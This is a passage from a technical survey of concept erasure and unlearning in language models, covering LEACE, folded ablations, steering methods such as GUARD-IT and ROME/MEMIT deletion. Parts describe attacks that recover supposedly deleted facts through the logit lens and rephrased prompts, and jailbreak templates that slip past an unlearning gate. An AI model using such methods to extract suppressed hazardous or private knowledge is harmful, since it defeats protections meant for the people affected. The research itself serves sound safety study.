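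Ablating one direction may not be enough to remove a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats this on what is left until no probe does much better than always guessing the most common label. INLP had to delete 264 directions from 768-dimensional vectors to hide 12 parts of speech.

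### What LEACE guarantees

INLP stops when its own probes fail. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced this trial and error with a theorem. Let $X$ be a model's state and $Z$ a label, such as whether the text is about Seattle. A linear predictor of $Z$ can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average state is the same for every label:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every } i$$

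One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average state. If all classes have the same average state, the predictor therefore does no better than if every text had that state, in which case it could only make a constant guess. For the other half, Belrose and colleagues show that a linear predictor can use any difference between the averages to lower the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

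Equal averages also mean that no entry of the state has any covariance with the label. An eraser therefore only has to project out the directions in which the two vary together. Many projections do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least on average:

$$r(x) = x - A^{+} Q A\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $A$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $Q$ keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The method subtracts the result from the state. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a concept with two labels, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space.

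Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Erasing gender from its representations of short biographies left linear classifiers no better than chance at guessing gender. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

But two groups with equal averages can still be distinguishable. Suppose that after erasure four texts about Seattle have the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 along some direction, and four texts about other cities all have 0. Both averages are 0, so the theorem's condition holds. Checking whether the value differs from zero still identifies every Seattle text. Even a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight texts correctly, which the theorem does not rule out because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random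 member of one group above a random member of the other. In this example it is 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

Every MLP after the erased layer applies a non-linear function, so it could in principle use information that no linear classifier detects. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to stop every non-linear function from recovering such information without damaging the state, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

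The guarantee also covers only one representation and one set of labelled data. Another layer may encode the concept in a different direction. The averages may also differ again on texts unlike the labelled ones, such as Korean questions about Seattle if all the labelled examples were in English.

Belrose and colleagues devised concept scrubbing to erase a concept at every layer. The method fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, computes the next layer's states from the erased ones, and fits the next eraser to those. They used it to remove part-of-speech information from several models. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser called SAL raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than guessing tokens from their frequency alone (2.90). SAL removes the same linear information,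 so the additional error presumably reflects damage to other things.

Parts of speech have millions of examples and affect every sentence. Belrose and colleagues write that much narrower concepts still need testing, and a single fact about the Space Needle is about as narrow as a target can be.

### Ablation as a test of use

Much of this research is meant to explain how models work, not to make them forget. A probe can detect information in a model's activations but can't show whether the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues therefore delete the information and measure whether the model's predictions get worse, a method they call amnesic probing.

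They applied it to BERT's final states, from which the model predicts words. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property deleted | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
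| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

BERT evidently uses part of speech to predict words, since deleting that information harms its predictions far more than deleting random directions does. A probe can also detect phrase boundaries in the states, but deleting this information does no harm, so the model doesn't appear to use it at this stage. The result for grammatical dependencies is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many random directions also ruins the model.

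In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the deleted labels and trained a new output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so deleting the dependency labels had also removed other information.

The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment across BERT's layers, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17.

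Elazar and colleagues remove a concept from a representation in BERT while an experiment runs, leaving the weights unchanged. They don't claim that BERT has lost its knowledge of nouns, and they describe the deleted information as only an approximation to the property they target.

### Folding an ablation into the weights

Directional ablation can be built into the saved model if it applies at every layer and token position. Everything in the residual stream comes from the embeddings, the output matrix of each attention layer and the $W_{proj}$ of each MLP, plus any biases (fixed vectors that the layers add). Folding the ablation into the model replaces each of these matrices $W$ with $PW$ and each bias $b$ with $Pb$.

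To see that this is exact, suppose that the ablated model and the folded model have the same stream $h$ before some layer, with no component along $\hat v$, so that $Ph = h$. The layer reads the same input in both models and computes the same inner vector $x$. The ablated model adds $Wx + b$ and then projects the result:

$$P(h + Wx + b) = Ph + PWx + Pb = h + (PW)x + Pb$$

The right-hand side is what the folded model computes. The new stream again has no component along $\hat v$, so the same argument applies at the next layer. The embeddings have to be included because they supply the first $h$, and no later layer would remove a component along $\hat v$ if they kept one.

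The derivation assumes that the model normalises only the copy of the stream that each layer reads, as GPT-2 and Llama do. BERT normalises the stream itself, which can bring back a component along $\hat v$. Some models also use the same matrix for the embeddings and the final word scores. An engineer would have to split that matrix into two copies and project only the one used for embeddings, since projecting the other could change the scores.

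The two-by-two memory from the discussion of ROME shows what folding does. Its values have a score for Seattle and a score for Paris, so the Seattle direction is $\hat v = (1, 0)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad PW = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Original | After ROME, uncorrelated entries | After folded ablation |
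|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited prompt | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related wording | (3.6, 0) | (1.2, 2.4) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1), a separate route | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Folding the ablation into the weights removes Seattle for every key, including the separate route that ROME leaves intact. It doesn't add a new answer, so Seattle and Paris both score zero.

### Input directions and output directions

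Like ROME, folding makes a rank-one change to the matrix, a column vector times a row vector:

$$\text{ROME: } W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,u^T \qquad\quad \text{Folding: } PW = W - \hat v\,(W^T\hat v)^T$$

The row vector determines how strongly each input triggers the change, and the column vector is added to the output in proportion. In ROME, the chosen key fixes $u$, whereas in folding the engineer chooses the output direction $\hat v$, which makes the row vector $W^T\hat v$. In the example, this is $(3, 2)$, the amounts that the two key entries contribute to Seattle.

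An input direction suits a single fact better. ROME can change where the model places the Space Needle and leave Pike Place Market in Seattle. Ablating the Seattle direction affects both, along with every other sentence in which the model needs that city, so it is much too broad for deleting a single fact.

Ablation's breadth may be useful for removing a whole concept, but the engineer has to decide which direction represents it. To make a model forget the Space Needle, one could ablate the direction for the tower. The tower's city, height and history would then be harder to retrieve, because the vector at "Needle" would no longer produce the right key. But the memory matrix would still return Seattle for that key. In the two-by-two example, the 3 in the first column would stay in the saved weights, and anything else that produced the key $(1, 0)$ would retrieve it.

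Even clearing an output direction removes less of a concept in a real model than in the example, where Seattle has an axis to itself. A real model may use one direction for the word "Seattle" just before the output, another for the city in its middle layers, and a third for "the Emerald City". Folding removes only the directions someone has found. It also weakens any other concept whose direction isn't at right angles to the one removed.

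### Ablations that don't fold

Suppose an ablation is applied only after layer 20. Earlier layers have added 9 points to the stream's Seattle component, and layer 20 adds 3 more. The ablation reduces the component to 0. Projecting layer 20's matrices removes only the 3, because the 9 is carried forward by addition and doesn't pass through any matrix. Projecting the earlier layers' matrices too would remove the 9, but it would also change the computation of any layer before 20 that used the Seattle component. An ablation that changes only what one layer reads, and not the stream itself, can be folded into the matrices that do the reading. Concept scrubbing is an ablation of this kind.

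*Gated ablation.* A gate $g(x)$ equals 1 on prompts about the unwanted topic and 0 otherwise:

$$h' = h - g(x)\,(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

A folded matrix would have to equal $PW$ on some prompts and $W$ on others, which no fixed matrix can do unless $W$ never writes along $\hat v$.

*Input-dependent ablation* also can't be written as a single $PW$, because the direction, and therefore $P$, changes with the prompt. Sparse-autoencoder ablation has the same difficulty, because the amount it subtracts depends non-linearly on the state. An engineer could make the change persistent by adding neurons that compute the gate or the feature inside the model, but those neurons would be cancelling Seattle while the old weights still supplied it.

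### Weight ablation in practice

Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, fold an ablation into image generators. They collect activations on a few prompts about the unwanted concept and on prompts about related concepts that they want to keep. If $P_F$ projects onto the main directions of the first set and $P_R$ onto those of the second, the operator is

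$$E = I - P_F(I - P_R)$$

which leaves every direction in the second set alone. They multiply $E$ into the key and value matrices of the layers where the generator reads the prompt. Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so projecting the values projects the output in the same way. Projecting the attention keys also changes the weights in that average, which makes the edit more than a folded ablation.

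For three celebrities, the share of images in which a detector recognised the person fell from 68.5% to 10.2% on ordinary prompts, and from 45.0% to 4.4% on adversarial prompts, which try to recover the erased concept. For three painters, the share of images showing their style fell from 65.5% to 20.7% on ordinary prompts. The edit is persistent, but it doesn't fully remove the style.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fix a direction during training so that they don't have to search for it. They trained small networks to compress a colour into four or five numbers and rebuild it. They used labels on about 0.09% of the examples to encourage the networks to represent red with the first number. They compared directional ablation, which they call reversible, with setting the weights into and out of that number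 to zero, which they call permanent removal.

In the first design, directional ablation raised the error on red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other listed colours intact. Zeroing the weights raised the error on red to 0.33 but damaged cyan just as badly, because cyan had come to depend on the same number. The second design kept other colours away from that number during training, and zeroing the weights then raised the error on red to 0.34, about what a random colour would give, without measurably harming the others. These figures come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs for each design.

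Fraser and Wielopolski qualify the word "permanent" because the ablation may leave traces, such as unusually small activations for red inputs, that would help someone recover what was removed. They have tested the method only on colours. A transformer might route the concept around the anchored direction through its residual connections.

### Self-repair

An ablation can also have less effect than expected because the rest of the model adjusts to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in a model recalling facts, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's most likely word. If an ablation lowers the score of "Seattle", those layers may subtract less from it, so the final score would fall by less than the ablated layer had contributed. Later papers on the subject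 include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

The compensation happens during a single run, without further training. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

Elazar and colleagues saw something similar in BERT. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Removing it from a layer in the second half lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The later layers may have rebuilt the information from other words in the sentence, or from non-linear traces that the removal missed.

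Ablating a direction $\hat v$ at every layer stops any layer from writing along it, so later layers can't restore the component that was removed. They could still supply the answer along other directions. So even if a fact survives the ablation of one layer, that layer may have been supplying it before.

### Steering with and without a gate

Two 2026 experiments on unlearning by changing activations got very different results. Both included Zephyr-7B and used two multiple-choice tests, WMDP for hazardous knowledge and MMLU for general knowledge. Unlearning should lower the WMDP score without changing the MMLU score.

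In January, Dang and colleagues reported that steering at run time didn't unlearn selectively. They added or ablated a direction for truthfulness at varying strengths, with no gate. The model's truthfulness changed as intended, but its WMDP and MMLU scores (54.4% and 58.4% for Zephyr before steering) either held steady or fell together.

Dang and colleagues also trained the weights to ablate the same direction on hazardous texts while leaving the hidden states on ordinary texts unchanged. Accuracy then fell to 32.9% on WMDP and 52.0% on MMLU. The trained version is more selective because its training data separate the texts to change from those to preserve. The researchers concede that even this training may only mask the knowledge. Their steering test also does not show how a direction for the hazardous knowledge itself would have performed.

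Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, which appeared in May, does derive its directions from the material to be forgotten. It first sorts the unwanted documents into clusters by topic and averages the model's states over each cluster. When a prompt arrives, a separate small text encoder compares it with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the model runs as usual. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the matching directions, removes the part they share with material to be kept, and rescales the result to give a vector $s$. It then changes the state at one early layer:

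$$h' = (h - \alpha s)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha s\|}$$

The fraction restores the state's original length, so only its direction changes. Strictly speaking, this is steering, because it subtracts a fixed amount of $s$ regardless of how much the state contains.

On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr's score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. Turani and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors that allows comparison with a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten. A 1-billion-parameter Llama under GUARD-IT did not differ significantly from this comparison model when 1% of the material was to be forgotten ($p = 0.77$), but it did at 5% ($p = 0.0014$). Differences are easier to detect in the larger sample, so the 1% result is weak evidence that the models match.

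The gate accounts for much of the selectivity. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every prompt, the same Llama model's general usefulness score dropped to zero. But the gate isn't sufficient by itself. When they kept it and replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse, the forgetting score was 0.13 instead of 0.68, because the model still gave the old answers a high probability.

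The two results are compatible because Dang and colleagues changed a direction unrelated to the hazardous material on every prompt, whereas GUARD-IT changes relevant directions on selected prompts. GUARD-IT's weak point is its gate, because a prompt that doesn't trigger it reaches the unmodified model. The gate fired on 86% of the questions about authors the model was meant to forget, and on 74% when Turani and colleagues wrapped those questions in common jailbreak templates (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards).

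The steering makes the forgotten texts look less familiar than texts the model was never trained on, and an attacker who knows this can often identify the forgotten ones.

GUARD-IT can't be written into the weights because it uses a gate, a direction that depends on the prompt, and a division by the state's length. The GUARD-IT paper doesn't present the method as removal. It states that the forgotten content stays in the parameters, and that anyone who has the weights or deletes the stored vectors gets the original model back.

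## Who claims that weight edits are permanent, and how do the claims for ablation differ?

The strongest claims that weight edits are permanent come from researchers who wanted to use them for deletion. Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME and MEMIT, claim only that their edits change a model's output about a fact. Some developers of run-time methods instead advertise that their interventions are easy to remove, because they don't change the saved model.

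### The case for deleting from the weights

In 2023, developers mostly kept sensitive information out of a model's answers by using human or AI feedback to train it to decline requests for that information. Patil and colleagues object that the model may still contain the information. They see a problem with a model that can explain how to make a bioweapon but is only trained not to. They also doubt that this training would satisfy a law that gives people the right to have their data removed.

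They give two reasons for deleting information from the weights instead. First, this should guarantee that no future prompt can extract it. Second, it should protect a model whose weights are public, where anyone with enough skill can read the hidden states. The activation methods they set aside can't protect such a model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without those methods.

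"Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?" argues that information has to be deleted from the weights, and it sets complete and persistent deletion as a goal. Its experiments show that ROME doesn't achieve this. The paper's attacks recovered the supposedly deleted answer from edited models up to 38% of the time.

### Unlearning as an edit to "I don't know"

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as a special case of editing. If $f_0$ is the original model and $X$ the set of questions to forget, the edited model $f$ should satisfy

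$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } x \in X \\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\varnothing$ is a refusal such as "I don't know". They reason that a model which has unlearned something should respond as it would to a question about material it never saw, and that developers usually train chat models to admit ignorance in that case.

A model that doesn't know the answer should say "I don't know", but so will a model that knows the answer and has learned to decline, so the response doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Patil and colleagues objected to the latter behaviour. Like ROME's loss, the equation constrains only outputs, so a model can satisfy it perfectly by suppressing the answer.

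Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generalise the connection in *KnowledgeSmith* by treating editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem, in which the model should match a target distribution on some prompts and stay unchanged on others. The target is a new fact for editing and a neutral distribution for unlearning. This objective, too, mostly constrains outputs, though it also penalises large changes to the weights. In their experiments, even the "unlearning" method redirects the model to an updated fact, which they consider closer to real use than erasure.

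Li and colleagues tested their proposal on 40 real-world facts that the models had learned in their main training and 20 facts about invented sales and employment contracts that the researchers had taught them. The scores below give the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer, first for the facts to forget and then for the facts to keep. A perfect method would score 0 on the facts to forget and match the unedited model on the facts to keep. Besides ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the table includes WISE, which stores edits in a separate side memory, and gradient difference, an ordinary unlearning method that trains the model away from the answers to forget while training it to retain the others.

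| Method | World facts, Llama 2 7B | World facts, Mistral 7B | Contracts, Llama 2 7B | Contracts, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | no result | 0.00 / 0.00 | no result |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
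| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |

ROME and MEMIT erased nearly everything, including the facts they should have kept. Li and colleagues attribute this to too many edits in a row, which push the weights too far. To avoid this, they join several questions into one and edit the model to answer the combined question with a single refusal. With 80 questions merged into 16, ROME scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632 on a scale where 2 is ideal and 1 means the model is either broken or has forgotten nothing. AlphaEdit scored 1.636 and gradient difference 1.596.

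AlphaEdit is the most convincing of the editors on world facts. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, AlphaEdit's score on the forgotten facts in Llama 2 rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while WISE's rose from 0.28 to 0.46. But on the contracts, AlphaEdit damaged far more of the remaining knowledge than gradient difference did.

These results support using editors as baselines for unlearning, as Li and colleagues recommend, but they are weak evidence of removal. The tests cover answers to the original questions, rephrased questions and questions about facts the model should keep, along with 20 people's ratings of the refusals. The tests don't include reading the hidden states or retraining the edited model. Li and colleagues name retraining without the data as the ideal, but they don't compare the edited model with one retrained that way.

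One of their measures, the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, weakly suggests that the old answers survived. On the forgotten facts, it was 0.35 both for AlphaEdit on Llama 2 and for GRACE, an editor that left most of those answers in place. If the measure is accurate, AlphaEdit changed the model's output and left the old answers as probable as GRACE did. But the measure looks unreliable, since the model that MEMIT had broken scored 0.82.

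### Redirection without removal

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) write that editing algorithms redirect an input to a new target instead of removing the old information. They still wanted to know how closely a redirected model can resemble one that never had the information.

They used the TOFU benchmark with Llama 2 7B and made an edit for every question about 10% of the benchmark's invented authors. They tried three kinds of new answer: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an evasive reply that acknowledges the topic. TOFU's forget quality is a p-value for the difference between the edited model and a comparison model trained without those authors, and researchers conventionally count anything above 0.05 as success.

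Only two of the nine combinations of editor and answer passed, and none of the four ordinary unlearning methods did. ROME with "dummy" had a forget quality of 0.121, but its general usefulness score was 0.153, against 0.614 for the comparison model. With the other two kinds of answer, ROME damaged the model so badly that it often produced no output.

The best result came from IKE with wrong answers, which reached a forget quality of 0.249 and a usefulness of 0.473. IKE places examples of the desired answers in the prompt and changes no weights, so the model still contains everything it had learned about the authors, and anyone who leaves out the examples gets the original answers. A high forget quality therefore doesn't prove that knowledge has left the weights. Hossain and Kagal warn against using IKE where users can access the knowledge inside the model.

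WISE instead failed because the version Li and colleagues used didn't apply its edits when the model wrote free text, so the model reproduced almost word for word the answers it was supposed to forget. Their lower WISE scores may therefore partly reflect a different setup.

### The case for an ablation that can be undone

The dispute over reversibility is clearest in two papers from October 2026, both about models that generate images. Image generators differ from language models in architecture and in what counts as forgetting, so the measured results don't apply directly to language models, but the arguments about who controls the intervention do.

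In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider a company that must stop its image generator from producing certain characters, styles or unsafe content. Takedown requests arrive one after another, and the rules may change. Each weight edit can interfere with earlier ones and is hard to undo. A run-time intervention leaves the weights unchanged, so the company can switch it on or off for each concept and combine several.

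RASteer takes the average difference between the model's activations on prompts with and without the concept. It then removes part of what this direction shares with concepts the company wants to keep, which gives a unit vector $d$. While the model generates an image, it changes each activation $c$ in the layers that read the prompt:

$$c' = c - \beta \max(\langle d, c\rangle, 0)\, d$$

With $\beta = 1$, this deletes any positive component along $d$, which is a one-sided form of directional ablation. The default, $\beta = 2$, replaces that component with a negative one of equal size.

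An ablation can work well without being saved in the weights. On a set of prompts that tend to produce nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images with a total of 612 exposed body parts. RASteer, an ablation of this kind, reduced this to 13, while the best weight-editing method reduced it to 83.

Combining interventions was less effective. When Wu and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, a classifier still recognised Mickey in 20.4% of the images meant to show him. When they also erased SpongeBob, that share rose to 34.2%.

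Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, reply that an added module the company can easily remove is also easy for an attacker to remove. When a company runs the generator as an online service, attackers can only send prompts, but when it publishes the weights, they can run the model without the module. Xiahou and colleagues also measured the delay that three run-time methods add to each image, and found it ranged from 14.4% to 125.8%, or roughly $110 to $960 per million images. They prefer direct editing because it "permanently modifies the model" at no extra cost per image.

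Their own method turns a run-time intervention into a weight change. A sparse autoencoder identifies the features tied to a concept, such as nudity, in one block of the model. The researchers multiply those features by a negative number, record what the block would then output, and train the block's weights to produce that output without the intervention. An attacker who has the model file can no longer undo the change simply by deleting a module.

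Here, "permanently" means that the change persists. The training rewards the block for producing the right output, so the block may have learned to cancel the concept, and the other blocks don't change. Under the threat model, the company also isn't responsible for what happens after someone modifies the published weights, so the claim doesn't cover durability.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Customers of an online service can't switch off either kind of intervention, and the company may well want to be able to reverse one. Once the weights are public, anyone willing to delete a few lines of code can remove a run-time ablation.

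### The three kinds of intervention compared

Engineers usually apply a run-time ablation through a hook, which is code that intercepts an activation and changes it. The table compares this with a folded ablation, which builds the same change into the weight matrices, and with ROME and MEMIT.

| | Hooked ablation | Folded ablation | ROME or MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations, while the model runs | Every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream | One MLP matrix (ROME) or several (MEMIT) |
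| Who can switch it off | Whoever runs the model | Whoever has the original weights; others must alter the edited file | Whoever has the original weights; others must alter the edited file |
| Scope | Usually a concept, including facts that share its direction | The same | One fact per edit; MEMIT makes thousands together |
| Formal guarantee | Nothing remains along the chosen direction where the hook acts; with LEACE, no linear predictor beats a constant guess on the fitted data | Same output as a hook at every layer, if the model normalises only the copy that each layer reads | ROME's published formula returns the new value exactly for the chosen key; MEMIT's is a least-squares compromise |
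| Permanence claimed | None; Wu and colleagues present reversibility as an advantage | Persistence; Fraser and Wielopolski call the related step of zeroing weights permanent removal, with caveats | Meng and colleagues claim a changed association; Patil and colleagues seek completeness |

Each guarantee covers a direction, a set of labelled data or a key, not the fact itself. To conclude that "the model no longer knows where the Space Needle is", we must also assume that the fact can affect the output only through that direction or key.

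Someone who has only the edited file can't restore the original matrix by changing a setting, but may still be able to recover the old answer from information the edit left in the model. If the original model was already public, releasing an edited version doesn't remove the copies people already have.

### From "in the weights" to "gone"

Those who claim that weight edits are permanent often argue that a model's knowledge is in its weights, so once an edit changes the weights and the change is saved, the knowledge is gone.

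An ablation applied through hooks leaves the weights unchanged, so they still hold all the information they held before. Changing the weights is therefore necessary for removing information, which justifies part of Patil and colleagues' position.

It isn't sufficient. Suppose an engineer adds 1 to every weight in the model and saves the file. Every number has changed, and the model probably produces nonsense. But anyone who knows what the engineer did can subtract 1 and get the old model back, so the file contains as much information as before. In the notation of Deeb and Roger's definition, where $Y$ is the answer to a question and $\theta$ the trained weights, any reversible change $U$ gives

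$$I(U(\theta); Y) = I(\theta; Y)$$

however large the change is and however long the file lasts.

Someone who has only the edited matrix and doesn't know the update can't reverse ROME in this way. But other keys and other matrices can still supply the old answer. The mutual information falls to zero only if no part of the file, alone or combined with others, reveals that answer, and editing one part of the file can't establish this.

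According to Hossain and Kagal, WISE stores all edited information in a side memory and retrieves it when needed, to avoid degrading the main memory. A developer can save and distribute both memories together, so the edit is persistent even though the main memory still holds the old knowledge by design.

Saving a change in the weights therefore establishes only persistence.

### When the facts are in a database

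Patil and colleagues say that "deleting" has a clear meaning for a database but not for a language model. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that store their facts in a database from the start.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Wherever the text stated a specific fact, the annotator inserted a lookup, such as a query for Napoleon's birthplace, followed by the answer. The answers went into a database of 54.6 million facts. The researchers left the looked-up answers out of the training loss, so the model was trained to produce the lookup but not to predict the answer. Deleting a fact's database entry makes the model forget it. On the TOFU unlearning benchmark, this method passed the forget-quality test without reducing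 the model's general usefulness.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleted facts are gone from a limited memory language model. They ran the published 382-million-parameter model with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval disabled. The last condition is meant to show what the weights still hold. To delete a fact, they removed every entry that matched it, including those under other names for the subject or relation.

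Over 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer without retrieval only 0.11% of the time. With retrieval on, it did so more often, at a rate that depended on the database:

| Database | Deleted answer still given |
|---|---|
| The published database | 0.7% |
| Small database, one entry per fact | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers added | 7.2% |
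| Differently worded entries with the same answer added | 13.6% |

In one case, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry that listed Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The model then answered from another entry, which listed the same city as the seat of government of "Government of United States".

Access to the fact has moved, as it does in an edited transformer, but here a log records which entries the system retrieved, so an administrator can find the second entry and delete it too. Nobody has a comparable list of the places where a conventional model stores "Seattle".

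The 0.11% figure is not conclusive. When retrieval is off, the lookup returns "unknown", and a model trained to rely on lookups may follow it even if its weights contain the answer. Raeesi and Roed also scored only the model's single most likely output, and they didn't probe its internal states or train it further. *Co-LMLM* (2026) tests a later version of the design and avoids the problem of the "unknown" result by making the model almost unable to start a lookup. Factual precision still dropped substantially, which suggests that much of the knowledge is outside the weights.

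Deleting records also does not settle what an organisation has promised to forget. *Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) studies systems that retrieve documents before answering. It points out that a duty of confidentiality often covers a statement, while the system enforces that duty by removing a document or restricting access to it. The system can therefore remove or restrict the right document and still disclose the statement in an answer.

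## Can the old answer still be drawn out of an edited model?

The simplest way to check whether an edited model can still produce the old answer is to try other prompts and read the hidden states, without changing the weights further. Patil and colleagues did this for edits intended as deletions.

### Twenty candidates per fact

They count an attack as successful if the right answer appears anywhere in a short list of candidates. For $N$ deleted facts with answers $y_i$ and candidate lists $C_i$, the success rate is

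$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer is in the list and 0 otherwise. The budget $B$ is 20 in the main experiments. A list can do as much harm as a single answer. A thief can try several passwords, and a harasser can write to several email addresses at once. And someone who asked for her work address to be deleted would hardly be satisfied if the model reliably produced it among 20 others.

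The researchers used the 587 CounterFact facts and another 454 from zsRE, all of which GPT-J knew. Every answer was a single token. They deleted one fact at a time, so the results don't reflect the damage that long runs of edits can cause.

Two of the attacks need access to the weights, and both use the logit lens. One takes the four highest-ranked words at each of layers 17 to 21. The other takes, at each of ten layers, the two words whose probability rises most from one layer to the next. If "Seattle" goes from 2% to 15% between two layers, this attack can find it even when several other words rank higher at both layers.

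The third attack requires only the ability to send prompts. A separate model rewrites the question in four ways, and the attacker samples five answers to each version. None of the three attacks requires the attacker to know the answer beforehand, although the researchers used 100 other facts to choose the best layers and list sizes.

### What the attacks recovered

The table gives the percentage of facts for which the old answer was among the 20 candidates. The targets, described earlier, are the reply "dummy", a minimal probability for the old answer (fact erasure), and a false replacement. The maximum-entropy target is one of the two that also act on the intermediate layers.

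| Editor and target | CounterFact: top words | CounterFact: rising words | CounterFact: rephrasing | zsRE: top words | zsRE: rising words | zsRE: rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 36.8 | 59.1 | 13.0 |
| ROME, fact erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 41.4 | 43.8 | 15.6 |
| ROME, false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 45.1 | 10.4 |
| ROME, maximum entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 18.5 |
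| MEMIT, "dummy" | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 29.3 |
| MEMIT, fact erasure | 39.2 | 46.2 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 22.2 |
| MEMIT, false answer | 98.6 | 98.8 | 36.4 | 89.7 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 29.7 |

The paper's best-known figure, 38%, comes from the first row, for ROME on CounterFact. Rephrasing recovered 29% of the same facts, and an attacker allowed only one candidate answer succeeded 18% of the time. On zsRE, attacks recovered 59% of the answers after editing with ROME and 89% after editing with MEMIT.

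ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 and MEMIT edits layers 5 to 7, but the top-words attack reads layers 17 to 21. The old answer therefore reached the later layers despite the edit and was outranked by other answers before the output, as one would expect if the edit had suppressed it.

Patil and colleagues report in their appendix that combining the maximum-entropy target with ordinary fine-tuning of one matrix had no measurable effect on GPT-J's answers. The attacks recovered 99.3%, 96.9% and 75.8% of the CounterFact answers from this practically unedited model. Compared with that baseline, ROME with "dummy" hid most of the answers that the attacks could otherwise find.

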